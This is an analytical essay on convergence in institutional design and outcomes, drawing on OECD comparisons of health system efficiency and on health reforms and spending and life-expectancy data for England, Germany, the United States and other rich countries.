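# Whether Different Institutional Designs Produce Similar Outcomes, and Why

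## What it means for outcomes to converge

Countries organise the same public tasks in different ways. Some governments pay for health care out of taxes, while others leave most of it to insurers. Some countries keep bank supervision inside the central bank, while others give it to a separate agency. Electricity may come from a regulated monopoly or from competing firms. Each of these is an *institutional design*, the formal arrangement of who decides, who pays, who provides and who supervises. Economists and political scientists have compared such designs for decades, often hoping to find the best one, and have often not found one. In a related line of research, which dates from the early 1960s, researchers study whether countries grow more alike over time, and why. They call this growing similarity *convergence*.

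Environmental regulation gave both groups an early puzzle. In the 1980s several teams compared how rich industrial countries controlled pollution and hazardous chemicals. David Vogel's *National Styles of Regulation*, for example, compared Great Britain with the United States. Regulatory styles differed widely, but the countries largely agreed on which risks called for state action and had similar successes and failures in cutting pollution, according to *State of the art*, Holzinger, Jörgens and Knill's review of research on environmental policy. Knoepfel and colleagues summed up the finding in 1987 as "different styles, similar content". The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, later found similarly that no type of health system was clearly more efficient than the others.

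The regulatory styles in this example belong to institutional design. The content is *policy output*, the rule or programme that a government adopts. Pollution is an *outcome*, something that happens in the world, as are deaths, prices, bank failures and blackouts in other fields. Which of these a study compares matters, because similarity in one is weak evidence of similarity in the next. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) limits its theory to outputs for this reason. Governments react to pressure by adopting programmes, but many other things affect what the programmes achieve, and adoption is a poor guide even to whether officials carry a programme out. Pollitt's *Convergence: The Useful Myth?* distinguishes convergence in debate, in reform decisions, in actual practice and in results. Convergence often stalls at one of these stages.

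### Growing alike and being alike

The pollution studies of the 1980s found similarity but did not examine whether the countries had been further apart before, and Knoepfel and colleagues themselves called for a fuller test of long-term convergence. Knill (2005), in *Cross-national policy convergence*, defines policy convergence as any increase in the similarity of some feature of a policy across a given set of jurisdictions over a given period. The same definition can be applied to outcomes. Two countries whose death rates have matched for fifty years have not converged in that time, while two whose rates still differ widely may have converged a great deal if the gap was once much larger.

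The usual measure is *sigma-convergence*, a fall in the standard deviation across countries between two dates. Take three countries that score 6, 8 and 10 on some outcome. Their mean is 8 and the deviations from it are −2, 0 and 2. The squares of these add up to 8. Dividing by one less than the number of countries gives 4, and the square root of 4 is a standard deviation of 2. Here are three things that could happen next:

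| Later scores, same order of countries | Mean | Standard deviation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 11 | 10 | 1 | Sigma-convergence, with a rising mean |
| 8, 10, 12 | 10 | 2 | Parallel movement, no convergence |
| 12, 10, 8 | 10 | 2 | Top and bottom swap places, no convergence |

The mean rises from 8 to 10 in every row, so averages alone don't show how the rows differ. The middle row, *parallel movement*, misleads people most. All the countries improve while the gaps between them persist, which can easily be mistaken for convergence.

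Researchers also use other measures of convergence, which can give conflicting results. Beta-convergence means that laggards catch up with leaders. It occurs in the top row, where the gains are 3, 2 and 1, but also in the bottom row, where the weakest country gains 6 and the strongest loses 2 but the spread does not shrink. Knill warns that catching up does not guarantee a smaller variance. Gamma-convergence means that the ranking changes, which happens only in the bottom row. Delta-convergence means that the distance to some model shrinks. If the model country stands at 12, every country's distance from it halves in the top row.

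Whether outcomes converge can also depend on whether gaps are measured in absolute or relative terms. If all three countries grow by a quarter, to 7.5, 10 and 12.5, the standard deviation rises to 2.5 even though the ratios between them stay the same. In the middle row of the table, the leader starts two-thirds above the laggard and ends half above it, so the relative gap narrows while the absolute gap stays the same. The choice of measure may decide the answer for health spending or electricity prices, which can grow for decades.

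The choice of countries may also affect whether outcomes appear to converge. Holzinger and Knill point out that a subgroup can converge on a position far from everyone else. If two members of a treaty start at 8 and 12 and both move to 14, while two outsiders stay at 6, the members become identical but the standard deviation for all four countries rises from 2.8 to 4.6.

### Different arrangements that do the same job

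Different rules can produce similar outcomes. Holzinger and Knill give the example of people caught in the rain, many of whom open umbrellas while others put on hats or look for shelter. They use it to show that whether people responded alike depends on how strictly one defines "alike", since nearly everyone did something but their responses varied. If all these people end up dry, they have reached the same outcome, and the umbrella, the hat and the shelter are *functional equivalents*, meaning different arrangements that do the same job.

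Equivalence is perhaps the most natural reading of "different styles, similar content", and it would explain why a search for the best design doesn't find one. But designs are equivalent only with respect to a particular function. Two health systems could match on life expectancy and still differ in waiting times or in what patients pay to have a broken leg treated, so researchers have to show equivalence separately for each outcome. Failing to find a difference is not enough to show it.

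### What a failure to find a difference shows

In the usual statistical test, a researcher assumes that two designs perform equally and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. Otherwise, the result is "not significant". This can happen because the designs do perform alike, or because there are too few countries or the data are too noisy to reveal a real difference. The test cannot distinguish between these cases, and the weaker the data, the less likely the researcher is to reject the assumption of equality.

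The mistake is common, even in leading journals. In *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald (2024) collected 279 claims of "no effect" from the abstracts of articles in five top economics journals. Nearly three-quarters stated that there was no effect without mentioning significance, size or lack of evidence. Fitzgerald then recomputed the estimates behind 135 such claims. Depending on the method, between 37% and 63% of them could not rule out effects larger than a conventional, lenient benchmark for a "small" effect. Those effects may not exist, but the articles did not have enough evidence to deny them. Economists surveyed by Fitzgerald predicted a failure rate of 35 to 38%, although they considered only 11 to 13% acceptable.

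The problem may be worse in political science, which supplies much of the work on institutions. *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered* (Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) examined over 16,000 tests from about 2,000 articles and estimated each test's power, which is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The usual target is 80%, but the median analysis had about 10%, so it would miss a real effect of the expected size about nine times out of ten. Comparisons of whole countries are unlikely to do better, since there are only a few dozen rich countries and only a handful of them use each design.

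To show that two designs perform equally well, a researcher needs an *equivalence test*, which reverses the usual burden of proof. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Before testing, the researcher sets a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one assuming that the true difference lies above the margin's upper bound and the other that it lies below the lower bound. The researcher may call the designs equivalent only if the data reject both assumptions. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference fits inside the margin.

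Suppose the smallest difference in life expectancy worth caring about is half a year, and three studies each estimate a gap of 0.2 years between two kinds of health system.

| Standard error | 90% interval, in years | Significant difference at 5%? | Equivalent within half a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −1.1 to 1.5 | No | No |
| 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.45 | No | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.12 to 0.28 | Yes | Yes |

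Many authors would report both of the top two rows as "no difference between systems". We learn almost nothing from the study in the top row, because a gap of more than a year in favour of one system is still quite possible. The bottom row shows a real difference that is too small to matter.

Whether two outcomes count as equivalent depends on the margin, and there is no formula for choosing it. Drug regulators by convention treat a generic drug as equivalent to the original if the confidence interval for the ratio of generic to original, on the relevant measurements, lies between 0.80 and 1.25. No such convention exists for health systems or power grids. Fitzgerald proposes surveying independent experts or affected parties about the smallest effect they would care about, so that authors cannot pick a margin to suit their result. For deaths or blackouts, though, the experts may well disagree.

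### Why governments adopt similar rules

The theory of convergence developed from the study of outputs. Bennett (1991) reviewed it in *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?*, after earlier work on data protection, where Europe and the United States had adopted much the same legal remedies through different processes. Bennett named four causes: emulation, networks of elites, harmonisation, and "penetration" by outside actors such as multinational firms. Holzinger and Knill reorganised this and similar lists into five mechanisms, each pairing a stimulus with a response.

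*Imposition* occurs when an outside power forces a government to adopt a policy. The typical case is a conditional loan from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank. Borrowers have little room to alter the policy, so the expected similarity is nearly complete, but only among governments that depend on the lender. *Theoretical framework*, a later book chapter by Holzinger and Knill, no longer treats imposition as a separate mechanism, partly because negotiating states are nearly always unequal in power and nobody can say where agreement ends and force begins.

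*Harmonisation* is convergence through agreed international rules. The rules bind only members, and they work better when members' obligations are more precise and easier to enforce. Holzinger and Knill expect minimum standards to raise the average, because lax countries must raise their standards and strict ones may keep theirs. A uniform standard should hardly change the average, because some countries move up and others down.

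*Regulatory competition* requires no agreement between governments. Each adjusts its rules to attract mobile firms and capital or keep them from leaving. Theorists mostly predict that rules on how firms produce, which add to costs, will loosen towards those of the laxest country. Rules on the products themselves could become laxer or stricter. A strict country that may lawfully keep out substandard goods can lead others to raise their standards. Regulatory competition should not affect policies with little bearing on trade, such as bird protection.

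*Transnational communication* requires only information about what others do. A government may study a foreign programme and adapt it, experts from several countries may work out a common solution, or an international organisation may promote a model through league tables and peer review. There is also plain *imitation*, which means adopting an arrangement because others have it, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. Imitation can be reasonable, because copying is quick and takes little effort, and the number of earlier adopters is some evidence of whether the arrangement works.

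Sociologists had also noticed organisations becoming more alike. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of a 1983 article, argue that the state and the professions have replaced market competition as the main force that makes organisations bureaucratic. They describe coercive processes (pressure from those an organisation depends on), mimetic processes (copying under uncertainty) and normative processes (the shared norms of trained professionals). Through these, people who sensibly set out to change their organisations make them more alike. If that is right, a design can spread widely without being any better than what it replaced. But Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, notes that DiMaggio and Powell did not mean to rank convergence above divergence.

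In *independent problem-solving*, several governments face the same problem and each responds without looking at the others. Bennett warned analysts not to infer an international cause merely because policies in several countries look alike. Holzinger and Knill do not expect much similarity from independent problem-solving unless the countries were already similar in culture, institutions or wealth. For example, most ageing societies will reform their pensions, but the new schemes may have little in common. In a later chapter, they hypothesise more generally that countries most easily become alike in having some policy on a problem, less easily in the instruments they choose, and least easily in the exact settings, such as a pollution limit.

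### From similar rules to similar results

All five mechanisms affect outcomes only indirectly, through the adoption of rules. Outcomes may not converge when rules do, and they can converge even when rules remain entirely different. Accounting for outcomes therefore also requires explanations that do not involve adopting a rule.

A *shared constraint* is a condition, such as technology, fuel cost or income, that limits every design alike. When the price of gas doubles, power stations that burn gas pay more for fuel whoever owns them. Such a constraint easily moves outcomes in parallel, but it makes them converge only if it limits the outliers more than the rest.

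*Feedback* occurs when a system corrects itself in response to its bad results. After a bank collapse or a long blackout, a country tends to repair whatever failed but keep its existing design. If the worst performers feel the most pressure, they should improve the most, and outcomes would converge while designs stayed as they were. But any very bad year is partly bad luck, so the worst performer will usually look better the next time even if nobody has repaired anything. Improvement by the worst performers is therefore weak evidence of feedback unless the overall spread of outcomes also shrinks or researchers can trace the repair itself.

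The remaining possibility is *weak measurement*, where the outcomes differ but the data are too poor to show it. A decline in measurement error can also look like convergence. If the true standard deviation across countries is 2 and independent errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, the measured standard deviation is 2.5, because the variances add (4 + 2.25 = 6.25). If statistical offices then eliminate the errors, the measured standard deviation falls to 2 even though the true spread has not changed.

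Holzinger and Knill themselves predict how many countries will converge, how closely, and in which direction. Expectations about timing and order follow from how each explanation works.

| Explanation | When change comes | Who moves first | Who becomes alike, and in what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposition | Soon after a loan or another outside demand | Governments that most need the money or support | Dependent states, in the imposed rules |
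| Harmonisation | Around the deadline for compliance | Members, at roughly the same time | Members only, in the rules the agreement covers |
| Regulatory competition | After barriers to trade or capital fall | Governments most exposed to mobile firms | Open market economies, in rules that affect costs or market access |
| Transnational communication, including imitation | After a visible model appears; slowly, then fast, then slowly | A pioneer, then countries with close ties to it | Countries that share a language, culture or networks, in rules, whether or not results improve |
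| Independent problem-solving | When the problem reaches each country | Whoever meets the problem first, with or without foreign contacts | Countries with the same problem, in having a response more than in its details |
| Shared constraint | When the constraint tightens or loosens | Nobody needs to adopt anything | All units under the constraint, in outcomes, though gaps may persist |
| Feedback | After a bad result | The worst performers | Units with poor results come to resemble better ones, in outcomes; designs can stay different |
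| Weak measurement | No real change; apparent similarity fades as data improve | Nobody | Any units with noisy data, in reported outcomes only |

Some of these patterns are easier to tell apart in theory than in the data. When adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again, the number of adopters over time forms an S-shaped curve, which Knill reports is a common finding in studies of how policies spread. But governments that had never heard of one another would produce the same curve if a problem such as ageing reached a few of them early, most in the middle and a few late. The order of adoption is more informative, because imitation should spread between governments that are in contact, while independent responses should appear in the order that the problem reaches each government.

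Busch and Jörgens, whose work Holzinger and colleagues summarise, tracked 22 environmental policy innovations across 43 countries from 1945 to 2000. Adoption peaked around the United Nations environmental conferences of 1972 and 1992, which is hard to explain if governments acted alone. Busch and Jörgens found that voluntary imitation and learning, binding law and outside conditions all contributed, but so did independent responses to pressing problems. These findings concern laws and ministries, so pollution would have to be measured separately to tell whether it converged too.

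## Health system types and efficiency in the OECD

OECD researchers have compared types of health system twice, and both times concluded that no type was clearly the most efficient. *Health Care Systems* (Joumard, André and Nicq, 2010) covered 29 countries, and its update, *How Do Health System Features Influence Health System Performance?* (OECD and the Health Foundation, 2025), covered 37. In both studies, the researchers grouped countries with similar institutional designs, scored each country on how much health it gets for its spending, and compared the groups' scores.

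### Sorting countries into types

The OECD's *Does one “best” health system exist?*, a chapter of the 2025 report, compares whole health systems using five indicators from a survey of governments. One describes whether basic coverage comes from the state for all residents, from a single insurer, or from several insurers, with or without a choice between them. Another measures how much primary and outpatient specialist care private doctors provide. The other three are patients' freedom to choose a doctor or hospital, the share of health spending that goes through voluntary insurance on top of basic coverage, and *gatekeeping*, which means patients need a referral from a primary care doctor to see a specialist.

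An algorithm then grouped the countries. It started with each country in its own group and repeatedly merged the groups whose merger added least to the differences within groups. This produced seven clusters, but the OECD found some placements hard to explain, including those of Slovenia and Costa Rica, so its experts used their judgement to adjust the clusters and ended up with eight. The scores in the table run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most efficient.

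| Cluster | Main features | Countries | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Market provision; patients choose among several basic insurers | Germany, Israel, Netherlands, Slovak Republic, Switzerland | 0.65 | 0.48–0.82 |
| 2 | Market provision; public basic insurance with much private top-up cover; moderate gatekeeping | Australia, Belgium, Canada, France | 0.71 | 0.59–0.84 |
| 3 | Private provision; little top-up cover; no gatekeeping | Austria, Czechia, Greece, Japan, Korea, Luxembourg | 0.67 | 0.49–0.85 |
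| 4 | Mixed provision; several insurers; limited choice of provider | Chile, Colombia, Mexico | 0.62 | 0.51–0.73 |
| 5 | Mixed provision; single insurer; ample choice of provider | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 0.21 | 0.01–0.41 |
| 6 | Free choice of provider; no gatekeeping | Hungary, Iceland, Türkiye | 0.58 | 0.24–0.92 |
| 7 | Regulated public system; very limited choice of provider; strong gatekeeping | Costa Rica, Finland, Portugal, Spain | 0.64 | 0.56–0.71 |
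| 8 | Regulated public system; wider choice of provider | Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Ireland, United Kingdom, Italy, Poland, Slovenia, New Zealand | 0.64 | 0.56–0.71 |

Neither study's grouping includes the United States, which spends far more than any other member. Of the 29 countries in both groupings, only Denmark, Hungary, Mexico and Sweden changed group, so there is little sign that the designs themselves converged.

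### How a country gets its score

The scores come from *data envelopment analysis* (DEA), which compares each country with the best results others achieve for similar spending. In the 2025 report, the input is health spending as a share of GDP. The output is age-standardised mortality in 2019, which is the death rate a country would have if its population had a standard mix of ages. Without that adjustment, a country with many old people would look unhealthy just because old people die more often.

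Suppose countries A and B both spend 9% of GDP on health. A has 800 deaths per 100,000 people and B has 1,000. DEA treats more output as better, so the analyst has to convert the death rates into a measure that rises as deaths fall, for instance by subtracting them from 1,300. A's output is then 500 and B's is 300. A is the best performer and scores 1, while B scores 300/500, or 0.6. If B did as well as A with the same money, its output would rise by two-thirds.

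The size of the gap depends on how the analyst converts the rates into outputs. Subtracting them from 2,000 would give outputs of 1,200 and 1,000, and B would score 0.83. B's care is the same in both versions, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that a health system is 60% as good as the best one. Scores are useful mainly for comparing countries within one analysis.

Now suppose that B spends only 5% of GDP. No other country spends so little, so there is nothing to compare B with, and it can get a perfect score despite its higher mortality. The OECD warns that countries with unusual inputs may look efficient for this reason. Türkiye, for example, scores 0.78, but its interval runs from 0.56 to 0.98, the widest of the 37 countries.

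At the other end of the spending range, if a country spends at least as large a share of GDP on health as Korea, the OECD compares its mortality with Korea's. Spending above Korea's share doesn't affect the "efficiency" score, so the score ranks these countries only by mortality. Germany, for example, would still score 0.49 if it had the same mortality but spent only as large a share of GDP as Korea.

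Joumard and colleagues had instead used life expectancy at birth in 2007 as the output. Their inputs were health spending per person and an index that combined income, education, air pollution, diet, and past smoking and drinking. They estimated that if every country became as efficient as the best performers, life expectancy would rise by more than two years on average with no extra spending, whereas 10% more spending would add only three to four months. The potential gains from running health systems better seemed large, so the natural next question was whether some type of system was already more efficient.

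### Variation between and within the types

To find out how much the types matter, the OECD split the variation in scores into variation between clusters and variation within them. The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between each country's score and the overall average, which is about 1.39 for the 37 published scores. Replacing each country's score with its cluster's mean and repeating the calculation gives the variation between clusters, about 0.56. That is 40% of the total, in line with the 39.8% that the OECD reports.

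That share is large for a study whose main finding is that no type of system outperforms the others. In the 2010 study, the groups accounted for only 15% of the variation. But that study included none of the Baltic countries, which account for about 85% of the variation between clusters in the new one. Without them, the other seven clusters account for only about 5% of the variation among the remaining 34 countries. The 5% figure is approximate because the OECD rounds the country scores to two decimals.

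Even random groups would account for some of the variation. Their expected share is the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of countries minus one. For 34 countries sorted at random into seven groups, that is 6/33, or 18%. The expected share for the six groups in the 2010 study is also 18%. So the types in the 2010 study and the seven non-Baltic clusters in the new one did no better than chance. With all eight clusters, the expected share is 19%, well below the 40% the OECD found.

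No cluster stands out as the best, but the Baltic cluster is much worse than the rest. Its highest score is Estonia's 0.42, against an average of 0.61 for all countries, so the OECD's statement that good performers appear in every cluster doesn't hold there.

Neither study can show whether health outcomes converged. Each compares countries at essentially one date, and the two use different inputs and outputs, so a change in the spread of scores from one study to the other would not be evidence either way.

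### The Baltic countries

The low Baltic scores could result from the design the three countries share or from high mortality that has other causes. The best evidence that design is the cause is an OECD regression covering 2016 to 2022 that adjusted for income, education, inequality, unemployment, obesity, smoking, hospital beds and health workers. After these adjustments, only the Baltic cluster did significantly worse than cluster 1.

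The regression uses current smoking rates, though, and no measure of drinking. For most people who died in 2019, what they smoked and drank in the 1980s and 1990s probably mattered more than the population's habits in their last years. Joumard and colleagues allowed for this lag by using 1990 tobacco and alcohol figures to explain life expectancy in 2007. The regression also links greater income inequality to higher efficiency, an odd result that is a reason to be cautious about how well it separates the causes.

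The country scores suggest that history matters. Eight of the 37 countries were under communist rule until around 1990. They are spread over five of the eight clusters and average 0.34, while the other 29 countries average 0.69. This division accounts for about 55% of the variation in scores, more than all eight clusters together. A strong dividing line is easy to find after looking at the scores, so the 55% is probably somewhat too high. Communist rule may also reflect lower incomes, old habits or long neglect of hospitals. Still, the five indicators don't easily explain the pattern. Hungary's design differs from that of the Baltic countries, yet it scores only 0.23, and the Slovak Republic scores 0.42 while Switzerland, in the same cluster, scores 0.78.

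History doesn't fully explain the scores either. Latvia (0.10) and Lithuania (0.12) score far below most other formerly communist countries, while Estonia, with the same design as its neighbours, is level with Poland and the Slovak Republic. Separating the effect of history from that of design would require a country with the Baltic design and a different past, and the cluster contains none. A history of high mortality is still an obvious possible explanation, and the scores give no good reason to blame the single insurer or the free choice of doctor.

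### How much the lack of a difference shows

Outside the Baltic cluster, the seven means lie between 0.58 and 0.71. They look similar, but the intervals around them are wide, and some should be wider. The published intervals match the usual large-sample formula, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a cluster of three countries whose spread is estimated from those three alone, the correct multiplier is about 4.3. With that multiplier, the interval for Hungary, Iceland and Türkiye would cover the whole scale from 0 to 1, and the Baltic interval would run from below zero to about 0.66.

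The OECD also compared the clusters in pairs, using a test that pools the variation within clusters and corrects for the number of comparisons. The Baltic cluster scored significantly lower than clusters 1, 2, 3 and 8, but not 4, 6 or 7. Clusters 7 and 8 have the same mean, 0.64, but the Baltic gap is significant against cluster 8 and not cluster 7 because cluster 8 has nine countries and cluster 7 has four. Since a gap of more than 0.4 can fail to reach significance in this test, a modest advantage for one design can too.

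The OECD did not set a margin for an equivalence test, but the country scores give a rough idea of what such a test could establish. Politicians argue most about the choice between competing insurers (cluster 1) and a regulated public system (cluster 8), whose mean scores differ by about 0.02. With the spread pooled across all clusters, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.14 to 0.18. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, with competing insurers being better by about as much as Switzerland is better than Denmark (0.16), or with the public system being better by nearly as much.

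The grouping is also uncertain. The OECD notes that a clustering algorithm always produces clusters, whether or not the data contain any, and that there are no right answers to check them against. Other researchers have grouped health systems differently. The OECD's *Opportunities and challenges for the comparison of health system performance* gives several examples, including Gabani and colleagues, who distinguish three types by the main source of funding, Paris and colleagues, who distinguish four by the type of basic coverage, and Reibling and colleagues, who distinguish five by a mix of criteria that includes performance itself. The two OECD studies are also less closely linked than they seem, because the 2025 report describes its five indicators as the ones used for the earlier groups, but Joumard and colleagues state that their groups came from 20 indicators.

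Under any grouping, countries in the same group still differ a good deal in design. The six groups of 2010 accounted for a little over half of the variation in the institutional indicators. Switzerland and the Netherlands were in the same group, for example, although Swiss cantons have wide powers over health care and Dutch local governments have almost none. When efficiency varies more within groups than between them, some of the variation within groups may therefore come from differences in design. The finding is evidence against using broad types as a guide to performance, but much weaker evidence that institutions in general have little effect.

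### Changing the inputs and the output

The OECD reran the analysis with income, obesity, tobacco, pollution, hospital beds or health workers as a second input. The new country scores had correlations of between 0.87 and 1.00 with the original ones, which the OECD takes as a sign of robustness. But even with a high correlation across 37 countries, the scores of a few can change a lot. Adding health workers raises the mean of the Latin American cluster (Chile, Colombia and Mexico) from 0.62 to 0.88, moving it from sixth place to first. These countries have few health workers, so they may be efficient, or they may lack close comparators, as country B did when it spent only 5%.

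Replacing mortality with life expectancy has the opposite effect. All the scores then lie between 0.90 and 1.00, because life expectancy varies little relative to its level, and the Latin American cluster drops to 0.92, almost level with the Baltic one. The clusters account for about 53% of the variation, and for 40% even without the Baltic countries. Removing the Latin American countries as well lowers the share to about 9%, again less than random groups would produce on average. Most types therefore perform alike with either output, but the exceptions differ.

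The OECD attributes the shift to age structure, arguing that the Latin American populations are young and that life expectancy is not standardised for age. This is doubtful, because statisticians calculate life expectancy from the death rates at each age, so the number of old people in a country doesn't affect it. A more likely reason is that life expectancy gives more weight to deaths at young ages, which take away more years of life.

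Both outputs also leave out much of what health systems do. A hip replacement or good pain relief may greatly improve a patient's life without prolonging it. Joumard and colleagues accepted this limitation because they lacked comparable data on illness and disability. Comparing the groups, they also found that administrative costs tended to be higher where countries relied most on private insurance, and that inequality in the age at death tended to be lower in Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Both patterns had exceptions, and they thought that social conditions explained most health inequality.

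### Specific policies instead of types

The OECD argues that governments should stop looking for the best type of health system and improve particular policies within the one they have. The Health Foundation, the British charity that commissioned the work, said more bluntly that "anybody searching for the perfect health system should stop". Two further chapters of the 2025 report are meant to show what targeted policies can do.

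The OECD's *Does a strong primary care system improve performance?* compares rates of hospital admissions for asthma, chronic lung disease and heart failure that good primary care could have prevented. It groups countries by gatekeeping, whether patients have a regular doctor, and bonuses to primary care doctors for quality. Australia, Estonia, Lithuania, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were strong on all three. After adjustment for income, inequality, health habits and other factors, avoidable admissions were about 49% to 77% higher in the other four groups. This difference is much larger than any among the non-Baltic clusters. The group with the best primary care result includes Lithuania, which has one of the lowest overall efficiency scores.

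The result is fragile. It disappears for heart failure alone, and for asthma alone only two of the four groups differ significantly from the best one. In the same model, countries with several insurers and strong regional spending powers had about twice the avoidable admissions of countries with a single payer and similar regional powers. The coefficient on this difference in broad type is larger than the one on primary care, so it is hard to treat the primary care result as evidence that policies matter while ignoring type.

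The OECD's *Do financial incentives to providers improve performance?* examines treatable mortality, or early deaths that timely and effective care could have prevented. Countries that mainly paid doctors a fee for each service and had weak bonuses for quality had treatable mortality about 39% higher than countries with strong bonuses. Countries with equally weak bonuses but mixed payment methods had rates only about 10% higher, which was not a statistically significant difference. This suggests that fee-for-service payment matters at least as much as bonuses. In this paper, the type with several insurers and strong regional powers did somewhat better than its single-payer counterpart, although the difference narrowly missed significance at the 5% level.

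The way the researchers chose their indicators is a more basic problem. They first looked for the health system features to which treatable mortality seemed most sensitive, then grouped countries by most of those features, and then tested whether treatable mortality differed between the groups. Such a search will find some association even in random data, and the usual significance test does not correct for this. The main model also had 13 explanatory variables and only 42 observations. The OECD warns against reading either result as causal, and neither is strong enough to show that specific policies matter more than system type.

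Comparisons of countries within each group also support targeted reform. Joumard and colleagues found that the same reform could suit one system and not another. France had begun to pay hospitals by activity but still tightly regulated their staff and equipment. This left hospitals little room to respond, so looser rules might help. In Finland, where hospitals already took a very large share of health spending, the researchers suggested tighter rules might be needed. If they are right, an average across countries could show no effect of hospital regulation even though it mattered in both places.

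## Health spending and survival in England, Germany and the United States

National figures on spending and survival go back far enough to show whether outcomes converged, unlike the OECD's efficiency scores. England, Germany and the United States are useful cases because in the 1970s each had a nearly pure version of a different design. England had a national health service (NHS) funded by taxes, Germany had social insurance funds, and the United States combined private insurance with public programmes for the old and the poor. Most of the statistics cover the whole United Kingdom rather than England alone, but all four of its health services are funded mainly by taxes.

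### What the three countries borrowed

In *Explaining Health Care System Change*, Schmid, Cacace and colleagues (2010) traced how the three designs changed after the 1973 oil crisis, when public budgets stopped growing so easily. They argue that each type of system has typical failures that its usual tools can't fix, so governments turn to tools from other types.

| | England | Germany | United States |
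|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Workers and employers, through contributions to sickness funds | Employers and individuals, through private insurers; taxpayers for Medicare (mainly people over 65) and Medicaid (people with low incomes) |
| Who provides | Mostly state hospitals; self-employed family doctors | Public and private hospitals; private practices | Mostly private hospitals and practices |
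| Who regulated in the 1970s | Central government, through budgets and orders | Sickness funds and doctors' associations, by collective bargaining | Mainly the market, with government rules for the public programmes |
| Typical failures | Waiting lists, low productivity, too little investment | Weak cost control, reliance on wages for revenue | High costs, people without insurance |
| Later additions | Competition between hospitals | State budgets, then competition between funds | State price-setting, insurers' controls on care, subsidised insurance |

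In the 1990s the English NHS separated the bodies that buy care from the hospitals that provide it, so that hospitals had to compete for contracts. Hospitals struggled to work out what their treatments cost, so the state standardised the calculations. Schmid and colleagues also saw market reforms bring more state control elsewhere, which they called a "seesaw effect". According to *How does the NHS compare to the health care systems of other countries?* (Anandaciva, 2023), collaboration has since replaced competition as the organising principle in England, and recent reforms drew on American "accountable care", in which groups of providers take joint responsibility for a population's care and its cost.

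Germany's sickness funds were assigned their members, so they had little reason to keep contributions low, and costs rose sharply in the 1970s. The state responded by planning hospitals, setting budgets and controlling fees. In 1996, members gained the right to choose their fund, and funds began to compete. This gave funds a reason to attract healthy people and avoid sick ones, so the state made funds with healthier members compensate the others.

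Medicare and Medicaid brought state control into US health care in the 1960s. From the 1980s, private insurers built up managed care, limiting which doctors patients could see and which treatments they could have. Schmid and colleagues describe these limits as in some ways a functional equivalent of government regulation. Insurers relaxed some of them after a public backlash. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 expanded Medicaid and created marketplaces for subsidised private insurance, but did not achieve universal coverage.

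All three countries also adopted *diagnosis-related groups*, under which a hospital receives a fixed sum for each type of case. The hospital keeps whatever it saves, whereas payment by the day would let it earn more by keeping a hip patient longer. The countries used this method for different purposes, which is the reverse of functional equivalence. American Medicare used it to hold down costs, the English NHS to get more operations out of its hospitals, and Germany to support competition between providers that had largely regulated themselves.

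Schmid and colleagues call the result "hybrid" systems and treat hybridisation as a soft form of convergence. They attribute it mainly to governments solving their own problems, helped by the spread of ideas between countries, and consider imposition and regulatory competition the least plausible causes. But they chose these three countries because they were closest to the pure types, and a country at an extreme has little room to move except towards the middle. Some countries also reversed their reforms. New Zealand, for example, introduced competition between providers in 1993 and returned to local planning from 2000.

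The evidence on financing is firmer because it is based on a measure of spread. Schmid and colleagues found that the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the public share of health spending across 23 OECD countries fell from 22% in 1970 to 13% in 2006. Countries with low public shares tended to raise them, and countries with high shares relied more on private money. The US Census Bureau's *Health Expenditures as Percent of GDP by Country* (2008) gives OECD figures from which each country's share can be calculated. Between 1980 and 2004, the public share fell from 89% to 86% in Britain, rose from 41% to 45% in the United States, and stayed near 78% in Germany. The gap between Britain and the United States was still about 40 percentage points in 2004.

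This gap seems to have vanished in newer data, mostly because the OECD now counts American private insurance as compulsory. The 2024 figures in Gunja, Gumas and Williams (2026), *U.S. Health Care from a Global Perspective, 2026*, imply that government and compulsory schemes pay for 81% of health spending in Britain, 86% in Germany and 83% in the United States. Joining these figures to the older series would greatly overstate how far the countries have converged.

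### Spending and life expectancy since 1980

The table covers 14 rich countries with figures for all three dates. The earlier spending figures come from the Census Bureau, and the earlier life expectancies are averages of the figures for men and women in the CDC's *Life expectancy at birth and at age 65, by sex*. The latest figures come from Gunja and colleagues, except the two for the United States. The US spending figure of 17.2% comes from the OECD's *Health expenditure in relation to GDP* and is more comparable with the other countries' figures than the 18% in the US government's own accounts. US life expectancy in 2023 comes from *How Does U.S. Life Expectancy Compare to Other Countries?* (2026) by KFF, an American health policy research organisation.

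| | Spending, % of GDP, 1980 | 2000 | 2024 | Life expectancy, years, 1980 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 6.8 | 8.8 | 10.3 | 74.6 | 79.3 | 83.0 |
| Canada | 7.1 | 8.9 | 11.3 | 75.3 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| Denmark | 8.9 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 74.3 | 76.9 | 81.8 |
| France | 7.0 | 9.2 | 11.5 | 74.3 | 79.2 | 83.0 |
| Germany | 8.7 | 10.4 | 12.3 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 81.1 |
| Japan | 6.5 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 76.1 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
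| Netherlands | 7.2 | 7.9 | 10.0 | 75.9 | 78.2 | 81.9 |
| New Zealand | 5.9 | 7.7 | 10.1 | 73.2 | 78.4 | 82.0 |
| Norway | 7.0 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 75.9 | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Spain | 5.3 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 84.0 |
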